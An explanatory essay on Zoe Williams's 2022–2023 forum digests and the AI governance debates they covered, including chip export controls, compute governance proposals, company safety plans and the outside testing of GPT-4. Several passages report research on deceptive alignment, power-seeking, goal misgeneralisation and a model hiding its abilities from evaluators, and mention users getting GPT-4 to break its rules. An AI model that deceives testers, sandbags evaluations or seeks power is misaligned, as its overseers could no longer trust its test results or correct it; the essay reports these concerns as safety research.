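# AI governance and strategy in Zoe Williams's weekly forum summaries, August 2022 to May 2023

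## How the summaries were made and what period they cover

Between August 2022 and May 2023, Zoe Williams wrote 30 digests of the most upvoted posts on two public discussion sites, the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) and LessWrong. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. LessWrong serves the rationalist community, which grew out of an interest in reasoning well and took up the dangers of advanced AI early. Williams (not the Guardian columnist of the same name) worked at Rethink Priorities, a think tank that supported the series and does research for charities and funders across several causes. The digests covered many subjects besides AI. One issue in April 2023 also included posts on a malaria vaccine, an octopus farm in Mexico and six months of teaching in a French prison.

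Williams (2022) described the series in *Weekly Summaries (project)* as a weekly newsletter on posts with high karma, the score a post gets from readers' votes. The index on that page lists 29 issues and omits the one for 31 October to 6 November 2022, which appears in Williams's comment history. Of these 30 issues, 25 cover one week and five cover two or three. Their titles cover every day from 21 August 2022 to 7 May 2023 except Sunday 4 September, which was left out when she switched from Sunday-to-Saturday weeks to Monday-to-Sunday weeks.

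### Choosing and condensing posts

The series began as notes for Peter Wildeford at Rethink Priorities. Williams was his executive research assistant, and one of her tasks was to summarise his weekly reading. She made the notes public at the end of August 2022 and described her procedure in the first issue. Each week she listed the posts on each forum that had passed 40 karma by Sunday, read or skimmed them all, and summarised those that seemed relevant to Wildeford's work. A post that became popular late in the week could wait for the next issue. Posts that passed 40 karma but didn't seem relevant went into a list headed "Didn't Summarize", with a note asking authors not to read it as a judgement on quality. She also skimmed Twitter lists on AI, effective altruism, forecasting, national security and science, and summarised what she found in a short section, which had been dropped by the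 last issues.

She left out technical AI posts as well, because she lacked the background "to do them justice", but she soon relaxed this rule. By mid-September 2022 she had summarised an attempt by the research group Redwood Research to train a model never to continue a sentence with an injury, and in February 2023 she covered the discovery of a neuron in the language model GPT-2 that helps it choose "an" over "a". She usually told readers when she felt unsure of the material. In the first issue she warned that she had only skimmed a long critique of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and that her digest of several researchers' views on automating alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend) was based on somebody else's summary.

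Because posts were filtered by karma and relevance, the absence of a policy topic from the series is weak evidence that the forums ignored it. Karma measures what forum readers liked. Lizka and Ben West, who worked on the EA Forum, argued in a post that Williams summarised in February 2023 that karma overrates posts about the effective altruism community, since everyone can follow them and has an opinion. The ten highest-scoring posts of 2022 were all about the community, although such posts had received less than a third of all karma. A dry post on chip licensing is therefore at a disadvantage. The test of relevance then depended on one reader's interests.

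A typical entry has the post's title, its author's username and a summary of one sentence to several paragraphs, mostly in the form "the author argues". Sometimes Williams used the author's own abstract instead and labelled it. In *Summaries of top forum posts (24th − 30th April 2023)*, for example, the entry on Spain's trial of the EU's AI rules is entirely the authors' text. Many entries cover linkposts, which are forum posts that mainly point to an article published elsewhere, such as a newspaper report. In these cases, the reader gets Williams's summary of a forum user's post about the article. She often added a line or two on the leading comments when readers had disagreed with a post.

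The format changed over the nine months, partly at readers' request. The first issue did not name most of the authors, but a commenter asked for names and Williams promised them for the following week. By mid-September she had added a short selection at the top for people without time to read the rest. The early issues listed the two forums separately, while the later ones sorted posts from both under shared subject headings, including "AI". She raised the karma threshold for issues covering more than one week. Posts from 6 to 19 February 2023 needed at least 130 karma, more than three times the usual figure, because she had been on holiday. A section called "Special Mentions" included posts below the threshold that she thought were important or undervalued, such as Ben Cottier's study of what it costs to train large AI systems.

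A podcast followed within a month. A reader had suggested one under the first issue, and Coleman Snell took it on after Williams replied that she had no time to make it. It covered only EA Forum posts. Williams told a listener that she and Snell wanted to keep episodes to about 20 minutes, and that LessWrong posts tended to be more technical and hard to follow by ear. Listeners therefore missed much of the argument about how AI systems work that appeared in the written summaries.

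### Errors and corrections

Williams told readers in the first issue that she was going through a large volume of posts and would get things wrong, and she asked authors to write to her if she had misrepresented them. Later she began to seek corrections before publication by posting draft summaries as comments under the original posts. She opened these comments with "feel free to suggest edits!" and added that the text would appear in that week's issue. It is hard to tell how often authors suggested edits.

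The first recorded correction concerned a book-length report on climate change. Williams had written that its author considered climate change "one of the most important LT problems" (LT is short for longtermist, meaning concerned with the far future) but advised people to focus on other risks because climate change was less neglected, meaning that more people already worked on it. A reader found the sentence confusing and asked whether a "not" was missing. Williams reread the conclusion and explained that she had somewhat mistaken the author's position by relying on a passage about how neglected the other risks were. Her new sentence still described climate change as an important area, but added the report's claim that some other global catastrophic risks, such as engineered or natural pandemics, were larger as well as more neglected.

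The second case was Williams's summary of "Inner Misalignment in 'Simulator' LLMs", a LessWrong post by Adam Scherlis, in the issue for 30 January to 5 February 2023. The post discusses the idea that a large language model (LLM) is best understood as simulating characters, such as a helpful assistant, and how reassuring that should be. Williams wrote that things could still go wrong if developers ask for the wrong character, or if they ask for the right one and get a character with hidden motives. Scherlis replied that the summary was inaccurate and repeated the mistake he had written the post to correct. He had distinguished four problems and she had covered two, omitting the one that worried him most. He offered to write a replacement when he found time, and asked that the issue otherwise link to his post without a summary. The LessWrong copy of the issue still has her original summary.

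Another reader of the same issue pointed out a smaller distortion. Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, had written that an AI would be oriented around a particular goal once it had "fully completed the transition to hard superintelligence". Williams's summary said this happened by the time an AI "reaches superintelligence", which is both earlier and a bolder claim. Distinctions and qualifications are lost first when several thousand words are cut to a paragraph, and all three complaints concern one or the other. The summaries are a fair guide to what a post was about and which side its author took, but only the original is a reliable source for how confident the author was or exactly where two positions differ.

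### The seven-month overview

In March 2023 Williams combined the AI material into a longer post on seven months of AI safety discussion, which she listed as a 17-minute read. It is arranged by theme, so posts from different months can appear together. It opens with key points and a directory of resources, then covers recent AI systems and the public's reaction to them, governance, technical safety research, outreach and careers, and finally arguments for and against a high existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects). The governance section includes safety standards, proposals to slow AI development, government policy and forecasting. An appendix links to the weekly AI summaries from August to February. Wildeford gave guidance, and Akash Wasil and Erich Grunewald commented on the draft.

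Williams said in a disclaimer that the piece was a blog post, not a research report, and that it was produced quickly and fell below Rethink Priorities' usual standards of substance and checking. It was not meant to cover work published outside the two forums, and within governance it covered only approaches that had seen some movement or discussion in those months.

She also admitted that the technical section covered a smaller share of the available material than the governance section did, because she had no technical background and could not keep up with it all. She asked readers to help her fill it in. The two sections are about the same length, but the forums had produced far more technical work than she could take in. A reader who assumed that the overview reflected the balance of topics on the forums would therefore overestimate how much attention the forums gave to policy.

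### How much of the AI coverage concerned governance

The last four issues, which run from 27 March to 7 May 2023, give a rough measure of how much of the AI coverage was about governance. Governance was most likely to dominate in these issues because they open with the pause letter, in which the Future of Life Institute called for a halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The table includes only entries under the heading "AI". An entry counts as governance if its summary is chiefly about what governments do or should do about AI, what companies that build AI models do, or whether development should go faster or slower. Forecasts of when some ability will arrive do not count, and neither do posts about safety charities or careers.

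| Issue (2023) | AI entries | Governments, companies or pace |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March–16 April | 14 | 4 |
| 17–23 April | 4 | 1 |
| 24–30 April | 7 | 2 |
| 1–7 May | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 32 | 10 |

The four in *Summaries of top forum posts 27th March to 16th April* are the pause letter, a poll on public support for a pause, a post praising the AI company DeepMind for keeping a low profile, and a post on OpenAI's new ChatGPT plug-ins. A list of policy ideas for the United States is the only one from the following week. The issue for 24 to 30 April has the Spanish trial and China's draft rules for generative AI. *Summaries of top forum posts 1st to 7th May 2023* adds new White House measures, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and an essay by Kelsey Piper on the costs of caution.

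Ten of the 32 entries, a little under a third, concern governance. Steven Byrnes remarked, in a post mainly about the limits of language models, that a pause might leave developers more time to look for better algorithms, and Soares wanted researchers to keep some findings private if they could speed up AI progress. Both cases are debatable, and a looser rule would admit them and perhaps a few more. Entries under other headings could also count, such as Jason Crawford's attack on regulation by review and approval, which is plainly relevant to AI but sits under "Philosophy and Methodologies" in the last issue. Even with these additions, governance would not be the main subject, because most of the remaining entries dealt with forecasting, technical alignment or the growth of the field.

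### The end of the series

Williams published the last issue on 9 May 2023. On 17 May she announced a hiatus, explaining that she had become an AI governance and strategy research manager at Rethink Priorities. The organisation planned to use a reader survey to rethink the format, hire someone new to run the project, and resume in about four to six months. As of April 2026, the series page listed no later issue by Williams.

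The series ended too early to cover three important events in AI governance. On 22 May 2023 OpenAI's leaders published "Governance of superintelligence", which proposed an international authority to inspect the most powerful AI projects. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The British government published its AI white paper in March, while the series was running, but did not hold its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park until November.

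She might not have covered all of them even if she had continued. An EA Forum linkpost about the OpenAI proposal received 5 karma, far below her threshold, while one about Prime Minister Rishi Sunak mentioning "existential threats" to AI executives that same week reached 44. She also didn't discuss the CAIS statement in the forum's comments. As of July 2026, the newest comment on her EA Forum profile was a thank-you under the hiatus notice. She may well have written about these events elsewhere, given her new job.

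On 23 August 2023 Hamish McDoodles partly filled the gap with a weekly summary of both forums, which he generated with a GPT model and which gave each post a paragraph of about the same length. Readers welcomed it but soon noticed that its bylines left out co-authors and garbled some usernames, and he began fixing these errors. The summary also left out commenters' criticisms of posts, which Williams had often included. One reader who missed her weekly summaries asked whether the new ones could come out as a newsletter like hers.

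## Government policy and control of computing power

Computing power, or "compute", came up repeatedly in the policy posts that Williams summarised. Developers train a large AI model by running enormous amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, an article from the British research organisation GovAI, estimates that the compute used to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years.

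Chips are easier to control than the data and algorithms developers also need. Datasets and programs are easy to copy and hide. Advanced chips are physical goods from a handful of manufacturers, and a cluster big enough to train a leading model fills a large building and draws a lot of electricity. A government can therefore track chips to learn who is developing what, and subsidise or limit access to them. GovAI calls this compute governance. It becomes less effective as better algorithms let developers get the same results from fewer chips, which was already happening. Williams's seven-month overview included an estimate by the research group Epoch that algorithmic progress accounted for roughly 40% of the improvement in image classification, mostly because newer methods needed less compute.

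### The export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Williams first reported this in one line of the issue for 26 September to 9 October. In the issue for 10 to 16 October she wrote two sentences about a forum post in which Stephen Clare asked what the rules meant for existential risk.

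Clare had also explained how the controls worked, drawing on an analysis by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The controls block four successive ways for China to obtain advanced chips. First, China could buy them. The US had already banned sales to the Chinese military, but it extended the ban to all Chinese buyers because China deliberately blurs the line between military and civilian organisations. Second, a Chinese company could design its own chips, but the rules also cover the specialised design software. Third, it could use older software, but it would still need advanced manufacturing equipment, which the rules also cover, and US citizens may no longer maintain such equipment in China. Fourth, China could try to build the equipment itself, but the rules restrict exports of the components.

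Williams kept Clare's three questions but left out his reasoning. Clare didn't know whether the controls would hold China back by years or by decades, and thought they might eventually lead to a strong Chinese industry that didn't depend on the US. He saw arguments both ways on the risk of war. Countries that trade less have less to lose by fighting, but if the danger is greatest when one power overtakes another, delaying that moment might make war less likely. He also worried about cooperation on pandemics and climate change. One commenter added that the US was giving up leverage, since it could no longer offer chips in return for Chinese safety standards.

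By March 2023 Williams had included the controls in the overview's key takeaways, describing them as a legal ban on American firms supplying China with various AI products (such as advanced chips), services and talent. The rules were less strict than a ban, because companies could apply for a licence. *Analysis: US restricts GPU sales to China*, a LessWrong post from the time, quoted a New York Times report that officials would refuse most applications but would consider some shipments to plants run by American or allied companies case by case. The rules also applied to more than American companies. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they covered some products made abroad with American technology and required Americans to get a licence before supporting the production of certain chips in China. Work nearly stopped at several semiconductor companies as American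 employees left Chinese projects.

The issue for 17 to 23 October linked to a new CSIS analysis and mentioned a $53 billion US commitment to semiconductor research and development. The money came from the CHIPS and Science Act, and most of it was for building factories rather than research.

The US government tightened the controls in October 2023. It partly relaxed them in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, but not its more advanced Blackwell chips.

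### Proposals for controlling chips and models at home

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI risk, proposed measures that, unlike export controls, would affect what American companies build. Williams summarised his *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) in the issue for 17 to 23 April. Muehlhauser wrote that the US generally regulates too much, but he made an exception for AI because half of the experts answering a survey thought it had a reasonable chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

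Four of Muehlhauser's 12 ideas deal directly with compute, and the most basic is a register of chips. The government would track every chip above a capability threshold, perhaps the one in the October 2022 controls, and anyone who wanted to assemble a large number of them would need a licence. He argued that without this step, a developer could evade the other rules by training on chips the authorities didn't know about.

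Muehlhauser would also require security features on the most advanced chips. These could show whether the owner was complying with export controls, report on a chip's activity without revealing trade secrets, limit how chips connect to one another, or shut them down remotely in an emergency. Manufacturers could add such features to chips already in use by updating their firmware (built-in software), although features in the silicon itself would be harder to tamper with. One objector on the EA Forum said this amounted to total surveillance of computers and would drive activity underground, and wondered about bringing a computer home from Mexico. Muehlhauser's proposal covers only cutting-edge chips, so it seems unlikely to affect ordinary travellers, but he did not explain what would stop a government from misusing remote shutdown.

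A third measure would control exports of the trained models to any country. It could apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as the amount $1 billion could buy in 2023. Muehlhauser also wanted some limits on API access, which lets outside programs send requests to a model, because a rival could use a model's answers to train a smaller model that performs about as well.

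The last is an off switch for large clusters and training runs. Muehlhauser suggested a power cutoff with no network connection. As far as he knew, most data centres lacked one, and he noted that a fire at a data centre in Strasbourg was worse because it had none. Remote shutdown through the chips could help, but an attacker might disable it.

The other ideas mostly concern developers. A company would need a licence to build a frontier model, meaning one with highly general abilities above some threshold. It would have to protect the model against theft during training and submit it to safety tests, some of them by an independent auditor. Williams condensed all 12 ideas well into nine bullet points and kept the word "tentatively". But she left out nearly everything about how the measures would work and how far Muehlhauser trusted them. He had warned that any of them could do more harm than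 good and that, to his knowledge, none was detailed enough to implement immediately. She should also have mentioned his unpaid seat on the board of Anthropic, an AI company that his licences and tests would apply to, although he held no shares and said the opinions were his own.

His footnotes list policies he chose to leave out. He leaned slightly against subsidies for chip factories and AI research because they would probably bring powerful AI sooner. He gave low priority to rules that only slow AI down now, since he thought it more important to be able to slow it later, in the most dangerous period. He thought the world needed global regulation but had seen no proposal that looked both feasible and effective. He guessed that the US should act first and then persuade other countries, as it was doing with the export controls.

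Williams listed the recommendations of *Policymaking In The Pause* (2023) beside Muehlhauser's. The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, published this brief on 12 April. Williams took its seven recommendations from a linkpost, *FLI report* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), which had copied them out. A later copy of the linkpost shows a score of 29, below her usual threshold of 40, so she may have included the brief because of Muehlhauser's more popular post. The two lists share five subjects.

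| Subject | Muehlhauser | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Track advanced chips and license large clusters | Regulate access |
| Outside checks | Safety tests of frontier models, partly by an independent auditor | Third-party auditing and certification |
| Leaks | Strict information security for frontier models | Measures to prevent and track leaks |
| Harm | Clarify developers' liability, especially for physical or financial harm | Establish liability |
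| Research | Fund particular kinds of safety and security research | Expand funding for technical safety research |

The institute also wanted national AI agencies and standards for identifying AI-generated content, which Muehlhauser's list did not include. Only Muehlhauser proposed incident reporting, as in aviation, and an antitrust exemption so that competing companies could cooperate on safety. The agreement between the two lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because both came out of the same small field and Muehlhauser said none of his ideas was original. The short headings also leave out differences. The Future of Life Institute's own table of contents limited mandatory auditing to "specific AI systems", but the forum version, which Williams reproduced, did not.

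In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, voluntarily promised the White House that they would test their AI systems before release, partly with independent experts.

Two weeks after the lists, Williams summarised Jason Crawford's case against requiring advance approval. He described how the boards that review medical research became stricter after a participant died, until researchers had to give people long consent forms to read and sign during a heart attack. The public blames regulators for accidents but hardly ever for delay, so regulators keep adding rules, which are harder to remove than to introduce. Crawford preferred tools such as liability law. His argument counts against Muehlhauser's licences but supports the liability rules on both lists. It is less persuasive for a disaster that would leave nobody to sue, which is the kind Muehlhauser feared most.

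### Whether governments should act yet

Holden Karnofsky, Muehlhauser's colleague at Open Philanthropy, had recently given governments more cautious advice. Williams reported in the overview that most of his suggestions were about preparing, by putting people with the right expertise and a careful attitude into the right posts. Beyond that, he recommended that governments wait or take low-risk steps such as paying for alignment research and information security, though he asked more of AI companies.

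Muehlhauser built his list on Karnofsky's account of the risk, so they differed more over timing and readiness than over the danger. Both recommended funding for alignment and security. Muehlhauser's proposals for licences and chip registers go much further than preparation, but he was answering people who had asked him for concrete policies after the recent advances in AI. He had also noticed that political opinion could shift quickly. By the time he published, OpenAI had released GPT-4 and the pause letter was in the news.

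A survey might have shown which view was more common among specialists. In the issue for 13 to 19 March 2023, Williams reported that Michael Aird and Max Räuker had surveyed 229 people who knew about longtermist AI governance, and that 107 had replied. The respondents described their overall plan for dealing with AI risk and said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are aims, such as passing a particular law, worth pursuing because they might make a good outcome more likely later. Aird and Räuker also asked them how large they thought the existential risk was and when they expected transformative AI.

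Williams gave no results from the survey. Readers had to request access to a folder to see a summary, and were told to look first at the conditions for sharing it. Her entry didn't mention that Aird and Räuker were her colleagues at Rethink Priorities. The survey had a 47% response rate from a hand-picked group, so it could measure opinion within a small field but not what AI experts in general wanted governments to do.

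### What governments did

The first American law on the subject that Williams covered was the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, in her issue for 6 to 12 March 2023. President Biden had signed it the previous December as part of the annual defence bill. The act requires the federal government to assess catastrophic risks, report to Congress and plan for prevention and recovery. It names pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, severe climate change and threats from new technologies such as AI. It places no duties on AI developers.

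The White House measures of 4 May 2023 were more specific, though also mild. Williams listed $140 million for seven new National AI Research Institutes, which would bring the total to 25, and a promise to release draft guidelines that summer on the government's own use of AI. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had also agreed to let the public test their models at DEFCON 31, a hacker conference. Judging by his footnotes, Muehlhauser might have thought the institute funding slightly harmful, because it paid for AI research in general.

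Her figures match the official fact sheet, but she omitted the purpose of the public test. The White House wanted to see how well the models fitted its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covers issues such as discrimination and privacy, and its framework for managing AI risks. Forum readers who had been following proposals to test models for dangerous abilities could easily have mistaken this for such a test.

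In Europe the main subject was the AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating. In an abstract that Williams used in *Summaries of top forum posts (24th − 30th April 2023)*, Guillem Bas, Jaime Sevilla and Mónica Ulloa explained that the act would ban some uses of AI and set requirements for systems in critical sectors. Companies would have to manage risks and quality and keep monitoring a system after they sold it. Spain would test enforcement first in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial of about three years. The three saw a chance to influence practice elsewhere and proposed additions that resemble the American lists, including outside audits, a database of incidents, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The EU adopted the act in 2024 and began to apply it in stages in February 2025, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying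 the requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to take effect in August 2026.

In the issue for 26 September to 9 October 2022, Williams also noted an EU "bill" to make it easier to sue companies for harm caused by their AI. It was a proposal from the European Commission, which announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

China published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023. Some people in AI safety took them as a sign that China was considering the risks and might one day join a treaty. Lao Mein, whose post Williams summarised in the issue for 24 to 30 April, called the draft a public relations statement that nobody in China was talking about, and thought any real concern was with near-term stability. He was wrong to treat it as mere publicity, because a revised version came into force that August. His view of the motive was more plausible, since the draft required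 generated content to reflect "core socialist values", which has little to do with losing control of an AI. But Chinese institutions had not ignored longer-term risks. A commenter on Clare's post about export controls had pointed out that principles published by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2019 encouraged research on the potential risks of superintelligence.

The summaries barely mention Britain. Williams reported in the issue for 24 to 30 October 2022 that a committee of MPs had opened an inquiry into AI governance ahead of a government white paper expected later that year. The white paper came out on 29 March 2023, and on 24 April the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to build British expertise in the large models behind systems like ChatGPT. Williams mentioned neither in the issues from 27 March to 7 May. The October item had come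 from her Twitter section, which she no longer ran, and the white paper came out during a three-week period for which she had raised the karma threshold.

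## The plans and conduct of AI companies

Most of the rules that forum authors wanted did not exist in early 2023, so AI companies largely decided for themselves what to train and when to release it. Williams covered the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's DeepMind.

### OpenAI's alignment plan and an employee's defence

The first issue, for 21 to 27 August 2022, covered OpenAI's plan for alignment. Williams described an iterative, empirical approach in which the company would try to align real, highly capable systems and improve its methods as AI advanced. Gwern Branwen's *August 2022 Gwern.net newsletter* (2022) summarized the plan as "InstructGPT, debate, & GPT for alignment research". InstructGPT is a language model that OpenAI trained on people's ratings of its answers. Debate is meant to help people judge work they don't understand well enough to rate reliably. Models argue against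 each other's answers, and a person judges. In the third part of the plan, models would eventually do alignment research themselves.

Williams mentioned that OpenAI discussed limitations, one of which threatens the whole plan. In the text that dmm (2022) copied into an online journal, OpenAI admitted that even the least capable models able to help with alignment research might be too dangerous unless properly aligned. Elsewhere in the same issue, Williams reported nearly the same point as an objection from Nate Soares, one of OpenAI's harshest critics, who thought that building an AI to help with alignment was no easier than building an aligned AI. Her readers could not have guessed from the word "limitations" that OpenAI and Soares agreed on where the plan might fail.

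The issue also had an entry on *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), which Williams mistakenly called "OpenAI's post". Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI employee, had chosen to write it and said the views were his own. The mistake is understandable, because Sam Altman and Mira Murati, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, had reviewed a draft.

Hilton ended the post with personal opinions. He thought OpenAI should focus more on alignment. If he had to choose between speeding up and slowing down its work on capabilities (making models more powerful), he guessed he would slow it down, though he was very unsure. A company would be unlikely to say this about itself, so his opinions would have shown readers that he was not speaking for OpenAI. Williams's entry left them out, with headings only for accurate and inaccurate beliefs.

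Hilton estimated that about 100 researchers at OpenAI worked on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy, and he confirmed that most employees had not joined mainly to reduce existential risk from AI. He said that most of OpenAI's interpretability research, which studies how a model arrives at its answers, had stopped when Chris Olah and others left to start Anthropic. But he denied that most of the other alignment researchers had gone there. Of the seven people on the main alignment team at the time of the split, four were still at OpenAI and none were at Anthropic.

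One critic on LessWrong objected that hardly anyone held three of the five beliefs Hilton rejected, so he seemed to be answering OpenAI's critics without addressing their stronger arguments. Hilton later became much more critical of OpenAI himself, and in March 2026 he added a note to *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* saying that many of the post's claims no longer held, and warned that the company and its leaders had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements".

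### "Planning for AGI and beyond"

In February 2023 OpenAI published a strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. In the issue for 13 to 19 March, Williams summarised the reaction of Scott Alexander, a blogger many forum users read. She drew on *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* (2023), a linkpost in which Akash Wasil selected passages from Alexander's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023).

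Alexander imagined ExxonMobil continuing as an ordinary oil company while promising to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat. He conceded that OpenAI had a better case than ExxonMobil, because the chatbots of the time were not very dangerous themselves, but he objected that each advance left alignment researchers less time. OpenAI had argued that releasing models gradually would let society adapt. Alexander replied that a company that believed this would wait for society to adapt before releasing the next model. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and was about to announce GPT-4.

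He then guessed at three better arguments for moving fast:

- Careful companies have a lead of perhaps two years and can use it up only once. They should save it for the period just before dangerous systems arrive, when researchers will have more relevant models to study.
- If researchers find the best algorithms early, further progress will depend on buying more chips, which is slow and conspicuous. Otherwise a moderately superhuman AI might discover the missing algorithms and improve itself very quickly.
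- A frightening but limited accident could bring about an international response, which would be more useful five years before the real danger than five months before it.

Alexander doubted all three. Rivals had matched OpenAI's language models within months, so its lead wasn't secure. The alignment researchers he had talked to already had more than enough to study. The arguments also required companies to become responsible later, just when their products would be most profitable. Wasil's selection included these replies but reduced the arguments to a few words each, which makes Alexander look more one-sided than he was.

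Even so, Alexander welcomed the document. OpenAI's charter already promised that the company would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI, and would help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years. Alexander wanted to know who would judge the odds and which rivals would qualify, but Wasil left these questions out. A reader commenting on Nate Soares's *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* (2023) quoted OpenAI's statement that it would "significantly change our plans" if the balance of benefits and harms from releasing models shifted. OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among those harms.

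### Anthropic and DeepMind

Williams summarised Anthropic's "Core Views on AI Safety" in the issue for 6 to 12 March 2023. The company expected rapid AI progress because models had kept improving as developers used more computation. It believed that nobody yet knew how to make a powerful AI helpful, honest and harmless, and that competition might lead companies to release systems they couldn't trust. Anthropic did not know how hard the safety problem would be, so it planned for a range of cases. If the problem proved very hard, it would warn others and perhaps direct collective resources towards temporarily halting AI progress. Williams did not mention what findings would lead the company to do this.

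The same issue covered slides by Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah of DeepMind's alignment team. Williams pointed out that they didn't speak for DeepMind as a whole, a distinction she had missed with Hilton's post. The team considered two training failures the most likely source of existential risk from AI. In specification gaming, a system follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns a goal that fits its training but makes it behave wrongly in new situations. An experiment in the following issue shows how this could happen. Researchers trained a virtual mouse in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner, then moved the cheese to see what the mouse had learned to look for. The DeepMind team feared that the two failures together could produce a model that seeks power and deceives people.

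Williams reported that the team did more work than OpenAI on interpretability and on tests for dangerous abilities. Both were looking for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

### Safety standards and the testing of GPT-4

These plans left open when a company should stop, which AI safety standards were meant to settle in advance. In the seven-month overview, Williams described a standard as a sentence with two blanks, one for the observed capability that would mark a system as dangerous and one for the safety and security measures its developer would then take. The measures could include ending a training run, withholding a model or withdrawing one already in use. A company might, for example, promise not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until it had effective safeguards.

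She also listed alternatives. Companies could agree to look for a particular behaviour, such as deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims only because doing so serves its other aims. They could also require a model to reach a minimum score on a safety or robustness test.

Williams gave three ways to put standards into practice. The leading companies could adopt them voluntarily, governments could enforce them and oversee anyone using large amounts of compute, or independent auditors could examine systems before training or release. Voluntary adoption is the quickest, but a company can abandon the standards when a rival pulls ahead. What auditors can examine depends on the access that companies grant or the law requires.

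Holden Karnofsky had taken leave from running Open Philanthropy to work on standards with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, and others. In a passage that Alexander quoted, OpenAI also called for public standards covering the same three decisions, and for independent audits before release. It added that the most advanced developers might at some point have to limit how fast they increased their use of compute.

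GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, was an early example of a model tested by an outside organisation. Williams reported that ARC had helped look for weaknesses in the model and had assessed it for power-seeking behaviour. She linked to a post claiming in its title that GPT-4 had failed to escape human control, and to another showing that users could still get it to break its rules. OpenAI had also asked expert forecasters how quieter publicity or a later release might reduce racing between AI companies. Williams didn't say what OpenAI did with their answers. On the day GPT-4 came out, Anthropic also released its chatbot, Claude, and Google opened access to its PaLM model.

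Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, was pleased that companies had begun such tests but pointed out that a deceptive model might hide its abilities from the testers, which would make a clean result worthless. In a post that Williams summarised in the same issue as GPT-4, he proposed also testing whether developers understood their models. They might have to predict how a model would behave in unfamiliar situations, or find a flaw that another team had planted in it. The test would have to allow any method of understanding a model while still being strict enough to catch dangerous failures, and Hubinger did not yet know how to design it. A strict version would probably have stopped every leading developer in 2023, since none could explain in any detail how its largest models worked.

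### Why a company may fail to pause

Raemon, a LessWrong user, argued in "'Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment' is organizationally hard", also in the issue for 13 to 19 March, that even a perfect test helps only if the company acts on the result. The plan in the title is to release more capable systems gradually and use weaker AI to help align each new one, much as OpenAI intended. It works only if the company uses slow or expensive safety techniques and stops when it isn't ready to continue.

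Raemon thought a company could agree to all this and still fail. Careful work is tedious, and staff may not notice when they should stop. A pause with no end date is especially hard to get an organisation to accept. Employees who disagree with it can leave and take their knowledge to a competitor, so the company may lose its lead without slowing the field much.

Raemon looked for solutions in research on organisations that do complex, dangerous work with very few failures, such as those in nuclear power. One example was Genesis Health System, a hospital group that greatly reduced accidents over eight years. If an AI company needed as long to change its habits, it would have to begin well before its models became dangerous. Raemon therefore wanted every AI company to make concrete plans for organisational reliability one of its top three priorities.

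The hospital example supports the point about time better than it supports any particular method. Hospitals have accidents often enough to count them and see whether a new procedure helps. An AI company trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened gets much less feedback. Raemon also noted that biology laboratories faced far more safety regulation than AI companies did, which slowed the laboratories considerably.

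### Race dynamics and investment

In "Hooray for stepping out of the limelight", which Williams summarised in the issue for 27 March to 16 April, Soares praised DeepMind because, since about 2016, it had publicised its achievements much less than it could have. He suspected that it was deliberately keeping AGI out of the public eye.

OpenAI had done the opposite with ChatGPT. In the overview, Williams gave her own view that large language models like ChatGPT had "kick-started race dynamics". As evidence, she wrote that Google had "recalibrated" the risk it would accept when releasing AI systems, to protect its search business, and that companies were investing heavily in AI. Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI, and Google put $300 million into Anthropic. According to an earlier issue, Google received about 10% of Anthropic and required it to spend the money on Google's computing services.

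Competition certainly increased, but "kick-started" is too strong. In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, written three months before ChatGPT came out, Hilton had already blamed the release of GPT-3 for "somewhat of a competitive spirit" around language models. Alexander dated the race to OpenAI's founding in 2015. One commenter on *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* blamed people worried about AI safety, since the leading companies had all presented themselves as concerned with it. Google, which owns DeepMind, sped up as soon as a rival had a popular product, which shows how little DeepMind's discretion could achieve alone.

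### Company practice since 2023

Anthropic and OpenAI both published standards of roughly this kind before the end of 2023. Determining whether a model had a dangerous ability proved harder than writing a rule about it. Anthropic (May 2025) explained in "Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections" that it had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold, but had strengthened the model's safeguards because it could no longer rule this out.

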